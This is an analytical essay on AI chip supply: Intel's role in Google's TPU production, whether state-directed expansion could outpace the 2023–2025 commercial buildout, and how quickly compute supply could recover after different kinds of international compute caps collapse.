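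TweakTown's *Google orders Intel Foundry to produce over three million TPUs for 2028* cites a report by The Information that Google ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for that year. Google's ninth-generation TPU will have four computing chiplets. If each package takes up twice as much room as a B200, 3 million of them would need the equivalent of about 31,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or roughly 70 to 80 percent of Intel's estimated capacity. An order that large could justify much of Intel's expansion.

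Forecasts of Google's total needs in 2028 differ too widely to show how much Intel will contribute. TweakTown gives just over 6 million TPUs for 2027 and 2028 together. Fubon, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, expects 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028 alone and says Google can't reach that target without Intel. The Next Web gives more than 35 million for 2028.

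It is also unclear whether Intel will make the TPUs' computing dies or only package the chips. TweakTown says Intel will manufacture the TPUs, while Herald Business' *Google to produce 3 million TPUs using Intel packaging* describes only packaging. If Intel only packages them, Google will still need computing dies from TSMC and memory from the same three makers that supply Nvidia. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues already considered wafers a tighter limit than packaging, and they say TSMC plans its CoWoS lines around the wafers it expects to have. Intel's packaging would then add finished chips only if wafers and memory also became easier to get. If Intel also made the computing dies, Google's order would add leading-edge wafers to AI chip production.

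## Would a government-directed expansion be faster than the commercial one?

A government that controlled the whole supply chain could probably have begun the expansion of 2023 to 2025 several months earlier and made it larger, but it could not have built fabs much faster. A government that controlled only part of the chain would probably have expanded supply more slowly than the companies did. CoWoS packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, about as fast as American aircraft production grew in the Second World War.

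### Why a government might be faster

Companies build a plant when they expect it to make a profit. A government can decide that it needs chips at almost any price and promise to buy everything a plant makes, which removes a company's main reason to wait. It can also waive permits and order toolmakers, builders and power companies to serve chip plants first. If it ignores profit, it can keep a line with poor yields running, or build two plants in case one fails.

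The industry lost some capacity during the boom by delaying construction. In 2024 Samsung halted work on its P5 chip plant at Pyeongtaek for nearly two years because of a market downturn, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea's mega chips gamble tests optimism of AI cycle*. A guaranteed buyer might have kept construction going. But it would not have helped Samsung's HBM3E memory pass Nvidia's tests, so the plant might not have relieved the memory shortage for Nvidia's chips.

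Toolmakers may also have had spare capacity. ASML sold 421 new lithography machines in 2023 and 380 in 2024, and heise online's *Lithography systems* gives 300 for 2025. Much of that fall could reflect lower sales of older models, since ASML's revenue rose in both years. But heise online reports that ASML also sold nine fewer EUV machines in 2024. Unless ASML had production problems that year, a government that ordered EUV machines in early 2023 could probably have received some by the end of 2024.

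### Why a government might be slower

The companies that expanded in 2023 could buy each part and machine from the best supplier in the world. A government acting alone, or against a rival bloc, might lose access to some of those suppliers.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated supply is at each stage using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration.

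| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |

ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the memory makers are South Korean and American, so no single government has authority over all of them. Akimitsu argues that the danger for a buyer is losing an input altogether, because a higher price for one input adds little to the cost of the finished product. More public money would not solve that problem quickly. China's government has backed its chip industry heavily, yet export controls on memory left Huawei without enough memory to use all its computing dies.

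Concentration can also help a government that has authority over a supplier. Taiwan's government could direct most of the world's advanced packaging by giving orders to one company. It would still need to import lithography machines and memory.

Prices also guided some of the investment decisions that a planner would have to make. When the shortage moved from packaging to memory in 2025, memory makers could earn more by expanding, and customers offered to pay for new production lines. A government with a fixed plan for packaging could have built far more packaging capacity than the memory supply could support. By 2026 suppliers' profits were so high that a subsidy would have added little incentive to expand.

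### How fast earlier crash programmes grew

The table gives rounded figures for four government programmes. The aircraft counts come from Richard Overy's *The Air War* (1980), and the shipping tonnage from Frederic Lane's *Ships for Victory* (1951), a history of the US Maritime Commission's wartime shipbuilding. The shell figures come from the US Army. Deadweight tons measure the weight a ship can carry.

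| Programme | Starting base | Growth per year | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, 1940–44 | 12,800 in 1940 | 2.1×, 1.8×, 1.8×, 1.1× | Machine tools, aluminium, engines |
| US merchant ships, 1940–44 | 0.6 million deadweight tons in 1940 | about 2×, 7×, 2.4×, 0.8× | Steel plate |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–21 | None | No meaningful factor | Plants, materials, skilled staff |
| US 155 mm shells, 2022–25 | about 14,000 a month | about 1.4× on average | Shell bodies, explosives, propellant |

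American factories built 96,300 aircraft in 1944, 7.5 times as many as in 1940, so output grew by an average factor of 1.7 a year. The total weight of aircraft built grew faster than their number because factories moved to heavy bombers, much as AI computing power grew faster than the number of chips. The country began with idle plants and millions of unemployed workers. The government paid for many new factories and stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed the car industry for war work.

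New factories still took years. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941 and completed the first bombers there in autumn 1942, but the plant didn't reach its full rate of about one an hour until spring 1944. Even with an urgent government order and almost unlimited money, it took three years to go from groundbreaking to full output. TSMC estimates that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up.

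American machine-tool makers also expanded quickly, raising shipments from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, or about 1.9-fold a year. The government helped by promising to buy machines before any factory had ordered them. Without the additional tools, the aircraft plants could not have been equipped so fast.

Merchant shipbuilding rose sevenfold in 1942, the fastest single-year growth in the table. The base was small, and many shipyards ordered in 1941 opened at about the same time. Most of them built the Liberty ship, a deliberately simple design with an old-fashioned steam engine, and assembled it from large welded sections. The first one took about eight months from keel to delivery, but by 1943 a typical ship took around six weeks.

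Steel then limited production. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission cancelled a contract for a huge new yard in New Orleans because there was not enough steel plate. Tonnage fell in 1944, partly because yards had moved to faster and more complicated ships.

Under Operation Warp Speed, the American government paid companies to make COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown which ones worked. It also gave their suppliers' contracts priority over other orders and sent army engineers to help expand plants. The US Government Accountability Office reported in February 2021 that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. It named limited manufacturing capacity and shortages of materials and skilled workers as the main difficulties.

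Pfizer went from making under 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 to about 3 billion in 2021, but a growth factor means little when production starts near zero. A billion doses also contain only 30 kilograms of the active ingredient, which existing drug plants could make after fairly small changes.

The 155 mm artillery shell is a much older and simpler product than an AI chip, and the United States had an urgent reason to make more of them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Yet output rose only from about 14,000 a month to about 40,000 a month in 2025, short of the Army's goal of 100,000 a month by October of that year. The Army relied on a few old plants for the metal bodies, and the United States had not made the explosive TNT since the 1980s. Congress provided the money in stages, and the government did not take over civilian factories as it had in 1942.

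Simple tooling was therefore not enough for fast growth. In the 1940s the government expanded the supply of tools and materials along with the final product, and it diverted resources from civilian industry on a huge scale. The government's shell programme did much less of both, and it grew more slowly than commercial high-bandwidth memory did in 2025.

### South Korea's plan to double memory capacity

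South Korea is the closest current example, although its government is supporting private companies rather than commanding them. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung announced a plan to double the country's memory capacity within five years, which requires growth of about 15 percent a year. HBM output probably grew by 60 to 90 percent in 2025 without such a plan.

Reports differ on what the target covers. The Korea Herald describes it as memory production capacity, while Financial Express' *Inside South Korea’s AI mega plan* gives it as DRAM output. Prokerala's *S. Korea pledges to double chip production in 5 years* reports that Lee spoke in September of semiconductor production capabilities in general. Doubling output would be easier than doubling wafer capacity, because newer processes fit more memory on each wafer.

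The plan is slower than the HBM ramp mainly because it covers a much larger industry. If memory makers ran 10 lines for HBM and 90 for ordinary DRAM (invented numbers), they could double the HBM lines by converting 10 DRAM lines, but total capacity would stay the same. Doubling the total would require 100 new lines and buildings to hold them.

Lee said the existing sites around Yongin and Pyeongtaek had reached their limits. Financial Express reports that the companies will start building additional plants in the Seoul area early but aim to complete them only in the mid-2030s, well after the five-year deadline. Any doubling by 2031 would therefore have to come from projects already under way and the first completed parts of new ones.

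The companies also keep control of their spending. Samsung and SK Hynix together pledged 3,200 trillion won ($2.07 trillion), but this includes projects they had already announced, and Samsung's 2,100 trillion won runs to 2040. Samsung said it could adjust its spending to market conditions, and SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said his company would watch demand. That flexibility protects them in a slump, but it makes the plan a poor test of what a state could do by guaranteeing purchases.

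Besides speed, the government wants new plants in the southwest, a region that gained little from the country's earlier industrial growth and is a stronghold of the ruling party. Two months before the announcement, Chey had expressed doubts about chip factories there. Lee says the southwest has spare electricity, so the location may help with power. But new plants there will need suppliers, water and skilled workers that established sites already have.

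South Korea's government has promised to speed up approvals, and some schedules have moved up. Samsung now aims to open its first Yongin fab in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned (*Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant*, The Korea Times, 2026). *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years* (Wang, 2026) reported in November that the government wanted new fabs to open at least two years early. These are targets, and the work can still slip. *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026) described compensation disputes at Samsung's Yongin site just before construction began.

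Samsung's new HBM packaging plant is a smaller example of how much such help can speed up construction. Samsung broke ground on the plant at its Onyang campus on 12 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (2026). It plans to start operating the line in June 2028, a year earlier than first scheduled and 19 months after groundbreaking, compared with 25 months for TSMC's packaging plant at Chiayi.

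Samsung is investing 46 trillion won at Onyang, of which 40 trillion is for equipment and only 6 trillion is for construction. Faster permits help with construction but not with getting equipment, which is also the main worry for the southwestern cluster. Local authorities there hope to start construction in 2027 and mass production in 2030. An industry official told The Korea Times that public support had concentrated on land and power, and that equipment could determine how soon the fabs open. Another official said that orders placed now should not face serious delays, but that a bottleneck could appear if demand stayed strong for years.

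### How fast toolmakers can expand

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines. The table applies the 30 percent increases that the company planned for 2027 and was considering for 2028.

| Machines per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| Immersion | 130 | 169 | 220 |

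Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that in October ASML was considering adding perhaps a dozen more EUV machines to the 110. If all twelve came in 2028, growth that year would be 44 percent instead of 30. ASML also plans to shorten assembly times, introduce faster models and upgrade machines that customers already have. These upgrades can raise chip output without new machines, so the counts in the table somewhat understate the added capacity.

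The plans for 2027 and 2028 rely on ASML's existing buildings and need no new cleanrooms, according to a summary of the July earnings call in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML is expanding its factory in Eindhoven, but the first part won't open until 2029. Unlimited government money in late 2026 would therefore add little output before 2029, unless ASML could find more room in its current halls.

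ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. If he is right, ASML could have prepared more assembly space had it expected this demand sooner. The company is still careful about demand. It asks for down payments that its finance chief called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, and it is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. A government guarantee could reduce the risk to ASML from a fall in demand, as the promises to American toolmakers did in the 1940s.

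ASML plans to increase output 1.3-fold a year, much slower than the 1.9-fold a year at which American machine tool output grew from 1939 to 1942. Many American firms made machine tools, and customers could often use a different firm's model. EUV machines are far more complex, and only ASML makes them. But fabs can expand even if ASML's output doesn't double, because each machine it delivers adds to those already working.

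If a government turned to new suppliers of other tools and materials, chipmakers would first have to test those suppliers' products. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix's $655 million chip test bed*, an executive at the Korean toolmaker TES said that evaluating a new material typically takes six months to two years, partly because companies must find suitable equipment and get time on it. SK Hynix is building a shared test line at Yongin for its smaller suppliers. The foundation that will run it hopes to cut the time it takes to bring new technologies to market by at least 30 percent, but has not explained that estimate. A government could pay for more such lines.

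### Which delays a government could remove

A government could convert some existing chipmaking capacity, as the United States converted car plants. If it had authority over TSMC, it could order the company to use phone makers' 3 nm wafers for AI chips. But AI products were already due to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, so without new capacity, giving AI all of them would raise its supply only about 1.7-fold.

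Memory makers have more capacity that a government could redirect to AI. SK Hynix used roughly 30 percent of its DRAM wafers for HBM in mid-2026, so converting the rest would give a one-time increase to about 3.3 times as many HBM wafers. The company would need many more machines to drill and stack the dies, and TrendForce estimated in 2023 that adding such lines takes 9 to 12 months. The conversion would severely hurt other DRAM buyers, and AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well.

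The table compares the main delays of 2023 to 2026 with what a government could do about them.

| Cause of delay | Typical length | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that demand would last | Several months for packaging, probably longer for fabs | Remove most of it by guaranteeing purchases |
| Permits for a large American fab | 12–18 months | Remove most of it |
| Preparing a new packaging or memory building | about 18 months | Save some months, or buy an existing building |
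| Waiting for tools | 6–24 months in 2026 | Move its own plants up the queue, but add few tools at first |
| Installing tools and starting production | 7–13 months | Save little, because experienced technicians are scarce |
| Reaching stable HBM yields | at least 6 months | Accept the waste, but not remove the delay |
| Making an AI chip, including its memory | 6–8 months | Almost nothing |

A government's power to decide who gets chipmaking tools first depends on where the toolmaker is based. The Netherlands could tell ASML whom to supply first, and the United States could do the same with Applied Materials and Lam Research. Other governments would have to bargain or pay for priority. Any government that got priority would be taking machines from other fabs, so world capacity would rise much less than that country's.

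In packaging, a government would have saved perhaps four months at the start. If TSMC had ordered new tools when OpenAI released ChatGPT, instead of waiting for its customer's call in April 2023, the first additional chips could have arrived in mid-2023. A larger first order would have gained more time. TSMC reportedly first planned for only about half the capacity it ended up building by the end of 2024, so a government that planned for more could have brought forward some of the growth of 2024 and 2025.

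A government-directed expansion would have improved most on the commercial one in leading-edge wafers, but that gain would have come much later. If construction of a 3 nm fab had started in January 2023, when TSMC was cutting its spending, the fab could have been ready between early 2025 and early 2026, in time to ease the wafer shortage of 2026.

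## How fast could supply grow after a compute cap collapsed?

If governments froze AI chip production for a few years and the freeze then collapsed, yearly output of AI computing power would probably take three to five years to grow tenfold. The total stock of computing power would double in a little over two years. A cap that limited only training runs would leave much more computing power available immediately, and a cap that closed the factories would leave much less. No government has tried any of these caps, so these figures are projections from the growth in supply from 2023 to 2025.

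### Three kinds of cap

Most published proposals would limit training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and let companies continue making chips. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets thresholds on the computing power used for training. Member countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and monitor how owners use them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent training runs above a threshold.

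The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario better known as Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China send all new AI chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies still make more chips each year. But governments auction permits that limit how fast new computing capacity comes into use, according to *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, a summary of the plan.

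There doesn't appear to be a published draft treaty that would freeze AI chip production at its current level. The closest idea is a cap-and-trade system for consumer hardware. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests this system if production of such hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments would limit total production, and manufacturers could buy and sell shares of it.

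The essay *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* proposes the deepest cut in AI chip supply. Governments would remove AI chips from use and close the factories that make them. They would compensate the companies and buy back unregistered chips, possibly for well above their value. They would also monitor former employees to make sure nobody restarted production in secret.

The table compares what each cap would leave behind. The last column assumes a three-year cap that began at the end of 2025. Before it began, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, 13.3 million of them in 2025. Under the training limit, output grows 2.5-fold a year. Under the deep cut, governments remove 98.5 percent of existing chips, the share that the AI Futures Project thinks they could locate (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The figures ignore chips that wear out.

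| Cap | Factories | Staff | Stock after three years (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | Still expanding | Employed, and still building new lines | about 230 million |
| Production freeze | Running at the old level | Employed, but out of practice at building new lines | about 60 million |
| Deep cut | Closed or dismantled | Dispersed | about 0.3 million |

### The first two years after a freeze

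Factories keep running during a production freeze, so chips would continue to arrive at the old rate after the freeze ended. The table gives estimates of when supply could rise above that rate, based on production and construction times from 2023 to 2026.

| Source of additional chips | First chips after the freeze ends |
|---|---|
| Finished chips in storage | Immediately |
| Stored computing dies and memory | about 2 months |
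| New wafers and memory from existing lines | 6–8 months |
| New packaging lines in existing buildings | 5–8 months plus installation with the tool deliveries of 2023; at least 20 months with the longest waits of 2026 |
| New packaging plants | about 2 years |
| New wafer fabs | 2–3 years, and another 1–2 years to reach full output |

Companies could therefore sell few additional chips in the first half-year unless they had stored parts.

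Idle lines would be the next source of supply, but a freeze at the current level would leave few of them apart from lines that were under construction when it began. If the agreement let chipmakers finish those lines, production could start soon after the collapse. If construction also had to stop, the first new wafer capacity would be years away.

### How long until output grows tenfold?

If output grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes ln 10 / ln *g* years to grow tenfold. The table applies this formula to four growth rates seen or planned during the boom. The last column adds half a year for making the first additional chips.

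| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Years to tenfold | With half a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Computing power sold per quarter, 2023 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2.5× | Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.9× | CoWoS packaging capacity, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.25× | TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafer capacity, planned average for 2022–2027 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Supply is very unlikely to grow at the sixfold rate after a production freeze. That rate depended on idle production lines and a change of chip generation, and after a freeze the lines would be full.

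Supply can grow 2.5-fold a year only if AI chip designers can take wafers from other customers and their chips keep getting faster. Both happened in 2024 and 2025. The 1.9-fold rate would apply if packaging were the bottleneck and each packaging wafer provided no more computing power than before.

Supply would grow at the slowest rate if AI chips already used every leading-edge wafer and their designs had stopped improving. That combination is unlikely, so ten years is best treated as an upper limit for a freeze that leaves the factories intact.

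### From yearly output to installed stock

A government worried about a rival's AI systems would care more about the total stock of computing power in use than about one year's production. At the end of 2025, that stock equalled about 1.5 years of output. After three more years with output frozen at the same level, it would equal 4.5 years. The table shows how long this stock would take to grow after the freeze ended, again assuming that output takes half a year to start rising.

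| Growth of yearly output | Years until the stock doubles | Years until the stock grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 2.5× | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 1.9× | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 1.25× | 3.4 | 10.8 |

The growth rate affects the time to double the stock much less than it affects the time to multiply output by ten. Even if output never grew, the stock would double in 4.5 years. So a government could expect the stock to take roughly two to three years to double, even without knowing how quickly factories would expand.

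The chip stock would take longer to double after a longer freeze, because new chips would add proportionally less to a larger stock. If output grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling the stock would take 2.7 years after a six-year freeze, instead of 2.2.

### Corrections for a different starting point

The observed rates combine several causes that could change separately. A simple projection can show how much each one matters.

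Suppose AI chips use 60 percent of the wafers suited to them when the freeze ends, about their expected share of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. After half a year, AI chip designers take over the rest, which raises output 1.7-fold. From then on, wafer capacity grows 35 percent a year, the middle of the range implied by TSMC's plans, and computing power per wafer grows 30 percent a year. The second rate is an assumption, somewhat below the 40 percent gain per Nvidia die in 2025. Packaging and memory keep up. Output then grows tenfold after

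0.5 + ln(10 / 1.67) / ln(1.35 × 1.30) = 3.7 years.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Years to tenfold output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | – |
| Chip designs stop improving | 6.5 | +2.8 |
| Designers have three years of improvements ready | 2.3 | −1.4 |
| Wafer capacity grows only 15 percent a year | 5.0 | +1.3 |
| New wafer capacity starts only after 2.5 years | 4.8 | +1.1 |
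| Other customers keep their wafers | 4.6 | +0.9 |
| 30 percent of lines are idle, as in 2023 | 3.1 | −0.6 |

Chip design matters most, and its effect depends partly on how the agreement measures production. If the freeze limits the number of wafers, companies can make faster chips every year and computing power will keep rising. If it limits H100-equivalents, they can't sell that extra power, but their engineers can still prepare better designs for when the freeze ends. Companies probably couldn't use a full three-year backlog of designs at once, because engineers need test production to find faults and new designs often depend on new manufacturing processes.

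The next largest effect comes from slower growth in wafer capacity, which could result from lost skills or weaker toolmakers. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify a shortage of skilled people as a bottleneck. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That is around a million times what 20 million H100s could perform in a year, so this limit wouldn't slow the first few years of a recovery.

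A freeze would probably affect some skills more than others. Operators would keep running existing lines, but the people who install tools and start up new fabs would have little work. Toolmakers such as ASML would lose most orders for new fabs and might have to shrink. The 15 percent in the table is only an illustration, since there is no comparable case of the industry trying to restart expansion after stopping for years.

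AI chips take up a larger share of wafers than they did in 2023, so their designers have far fewer left to take over from other customers. This is the main reason supply can't grow the way it did then. If other customers refuse to give up their wafers, AI's larger share adds less than a year to the time supply takes to grow.

A freeze on chips could also give companies time to overcome another obstacle, the shortage of electricity for data centres. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), electricity was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, before chip production became the tighter one in 2026. If companies could build power stations and data centres during the freeze, they could use new chips as soon as they arrived.

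### How economists model the cost of speed

Economists usually assume that expanding faster costs more, rather than that expansion has a fixed maximum rate. A company in a hurry may have to pay more for scarce tools, for example, or use less suitable suppliers. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, makes the same assumption.

Let *x* be the computing power added in a year divided by the existing stock. In GATE, each unit of new computing power then costs

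((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) / (χ*ax*)

times what it would cost with no hurry. The timescale *a* is two years by default, and the exponent χ is 4.

| Computing power added per year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit, compared with no hurry |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3× |
| 50% | 3.8× |
| 100% | 10× |
| 200% | 39× |

Adding computing power twice as fast therefore costs much more than twice as much. If annual additions rise from 50 to 100 percent of the stock, each unit costs 2.7 times as much and the total cost is 5.3 times as high.

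Epoch AI chose these values by judgement. It based the two-year timescale on VerWey's figures for fab construction. For the exponent, it started from the value of 2 that it uses for ordinary capital and assumed that chip production is much harder to expand. The results depend heavily on the exponent. If companies add computing power equal to the whole stock within a year, the cost multiple rises from 4.3 with an exponent of 3 to 24 with an exponent of 5.

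The default values fit the boom poorly. The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, which corresponds to an average *x* of about 1.1 and a cost multiple of about 12. Price estimates for AI chips don't suggest an increase that large.

Total spending gives a similar result. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of investment in computing, which would add about 36 percent to the 6.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2024. GATE assumes that 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, so the stock would grow by only about 6 percent on net. Companies actually added about 200 percent.

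GATE's own starting point gives a much better match, with growth of about 2.7-fold in the first year. But it assumes a stock equal to only about 320,000 H100s running continuously, partly because Epoch AI counted just a tenth of the hardware as available for AI. The match therefore does little to support the cost formula.

Another weakness of GATE for studying the end of a cap is that its cost of expansion depends on the stock of chips, not on the state of the fabs. GATE would give two countries with equal stocks the same cost even if one had working fabs and the other had demolished its fabs. It also makes the first growth after a freeze look cheap, because the stock is then large compared with yearly output.

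If 30 percent of chips fail each year, as GATE assumes, the stock after a three-year freeze would equal 2.6 years of output instead of the 4.5 projected earlier. But if output then grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would still take about 2.2 years to double.

### Does a cap store up a later jump?

One objection to a temporary cap is that it only delays progress and then releases it all at once. The strength of this objection depends on the cap.

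The argument is strongest against a limit on training runs. In the three-year example, the stock grows from 20 million to about 230 million H100-equivalents while the limit is in force. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could train with nearly 12 times as much computing power as was available when the limit began, without waiting for new chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computing power grow. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position. If it waits until 24 months into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because it then has more computing power for research.

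The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's main example, each country is willing to pay for enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, a condition that holds until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, and joint safety research would extend it to month 25.5. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start.

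These dates come from an illustrative model and depend on its assumptions, one of which is that computing power doubles every six months. That is fourfold growth a year, faster than the threefold growth of 2025. A production freeze would slow the process much more, since the stock in the example takes a year and a half to double and another three years to double again.

Gan's model measures how fast AI capabilities could catch up, not how fast factories could recover. There appears to be no published estimate of how long the chip industry would take to rebuild after a halt.

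Plan A's first answer to the objection is that, if the deal broke down, the countries would destroy computing power built after it was made, partly through kill switches that each side's rival controls, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Neither country could count on keeping the new chips if it broke the agreement.

Destroying the chips would work only briefly if the factories survived. In the three-year example, yearly output would be almost 16 times its starting level when the training limit collapsed. The factories could replace all the destroyed chips in about a year at that level, or in about nine months if output kept growing 2.5-fold a year. To gain more time, the countries would also have to disable factories or limit production beforehand.

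The second answer is to make advanced AI safe during the pause. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that an agreement which accomplished nothing would leave the world "right back where we started" when it fell apart. In Plan A, researchers therefore aim to finish the safety work within a decade or two. If they succeeded before the agreement failed, a jump in computing power would be less dangerous.

To avoid a sudden end, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development safely. Countries could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. This approach helps if the agreement ends as planned, but a country that breaks the agreement may also ignore the conditions for resuming development.

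The objection is weaker against a production freeze, which delays the growth of the stock instead of hiding it. Without a freeze, the stock in the example reaches 230 million H100-equivalents after three years. A three-year freeze followed by 2.5-fold annual growth delays that by about 3.2 years. The main things that could build up during the freeze are chip designs and better training methods, which let developers do more with the same chips.

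A deep cut would leave even less capacity to release. If governments had demolished the leading fabs, the first replacement would take three to five years to reach full output, judging by TSMC's estimates for building and starting up a fab. It would take longer if ASML and its suppliers had also closed, because the fab would have to wait for lithography machines. *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* argues that TSMC's employees hold its knowledge collectively, and no single employee has all of it. If that is right, dispersing the staff could delay a restart even more than demolishing the buildings.

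If governments closed the fabs but left the machines in place, production could resume much sooner. How much sooner would depend on how well the machines had been maintained and how many of the old staff came back. The essay also warns that dismantling the supply chain becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because more chips will exist and more companies will know how to make them.
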